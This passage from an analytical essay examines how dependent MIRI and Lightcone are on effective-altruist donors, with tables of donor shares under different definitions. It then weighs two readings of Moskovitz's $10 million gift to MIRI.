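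Tallinn is a borderline case. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) calls him an AI safety advocate, which describes what he funds, not whether he considers himself an effective altruist. He has probably also funded grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism through SFF and Founders Pledge. That is good evidence that he sympathises with the movement, but people often fund groups they don't belong to. Buterin's gifts to MIRI and Lightcone are even weaker evidence of belonging, because someone can worry about AI without accepting effective altruism's views on charity in general.

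| Donor | Coefficient Giving | Identifies with effective altruism | Wider circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz | Its main funder, with Tuna | Yes | Yes, though critical of rationalists |
| Tallinn | Separate | Uncertain | Yes |
| Buterin | Separate | Uncertain | Yes, as a repeated donor |
| MIRI's anonymous cryptocurrency investor | Apparently separate | Unknown | Probably |
| MIRI's anonymous donor of 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
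| Donors to the public campaigns | Mostly separate | Probably mixed | Probably most of them |

Some evidence suggests that the campaign donors belong to the wider circle, though this is partly a guess. Aaron Silverbook, who is on MIRI's list of people who gave about $5,000 or more, also wrote a collection of stories about Lightcone's team. Several Lightcone donors described years of reading LessWrong or attending its events. MIRI's new donors are more likely to include outsiders, since its book reached a much larger audience, but they gave only about 4% of the $16.3 million that MIRI received from its campaign and the gifts that followed.

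Whether MIRI and Lightcone count as dependent varies greatly with the definition. This table uses that $16.3 million for MIRI and, for Lightcone, the gifts and SFF recommendations from the withdrawal test. Lightcone's ranges also allow for a campaign total of up to $2.6 million, the most that SFF would match.

| Whose money counts as effective altruist | Share at MIRI | Share at Lightcone |
|---|---|---|
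| Coefficient Giving only | None known | None known |
| Moskovitz | 61% | 46%–64% |
| Moskovitz and Tallinn | 71% | 57%–73% |
| Everyone in the wider circle | 71%–100% | 57%–100%, probably near the top |

Someone could therefore call both organisations independent of effective altruism's main grantmaker, largely dependent on its main donor, and almost entirely dependent on people they already know. In 2021, however, two cryptocurrency donors gave 79% of MIRI's money. Neither clearly identified with the movement, so MIRI could reasonably claim independence by the second definition then, though probably not by the third.

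The second definition is the least useful of the three for most questions about influence, because a label doesn't give donors power over a charity. Donors have that power when only one person can replace their money, or when they are a circle of friends who might all change their minds together.

### How to read Moskovitz's gift to MIRI

One could see the $10 million as a return to an old dependence. After a few years of relying on cryptocurrency donors, MIRI again got most of its new income from the couple behind Open Philanthropy, and it will struggle to keep the staff it plans to hire without another gift of similar size. Moskovitz has written that he wants agency over his grants, so he may well expect to approve of what MIRI does with the next gift.

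The other reading is that Moskovitz came to support an organisation that had formed its views without him. MIRI has warned for over two decades that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, starting well before Open Philanthropy's first grant in 2016. It began campaigning to halt AI development while it was funded mostly by its savings. Its anonymous donor had also brought it up to its two-year reserve before Moskovitz gave, so it didn't urgently need his money.

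His public position partly overlaps with MIRI's. He told The New York Times in November 2026 that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its competitors should "slow down and stop racing". MIRI wants to go further. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026) reports that MIRI's president, Nate Soares, called on governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI systems in an interview published that October. At least on this point, MIRI hadn't moderated its demands to match its largest donor's statement.

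Funding MIRI would also be an odd way for Moskovitz to protect Anthropic, in which the couple were early investors. In early 2025 they moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally. A halt to AI development would presumably make that stake much less valuable and leave less for their other causes.

The second reading fits the public evidence better so far, but the two are compatible. MIRI may have formed its views without Moskovitz and still come to rely on his money. Influence is also hard to see while they agree, because a donor who likes what a charity is doing has no reason to apply pressure. A real disagreement would be more informative. If MIRI published something that Moskovitz strongly disliked, such as an attack on grants he had made, that would support the second reading, especially if its reserves were low at the time.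 The first reading would look much more likely if MIRI softened its criticism of Anthropic or effective altruism shortly before asking him for more money, and no change in the facts explained it.

MIRI could help settle the matter sooner by publishing the terms of the gift. A single unrestricted payment would support the second reading, while yearly instalments that Moskovitz could cancel would support the first. MIRI's future accounts should also show whether its budget grows faster than its income from other donors and sources.
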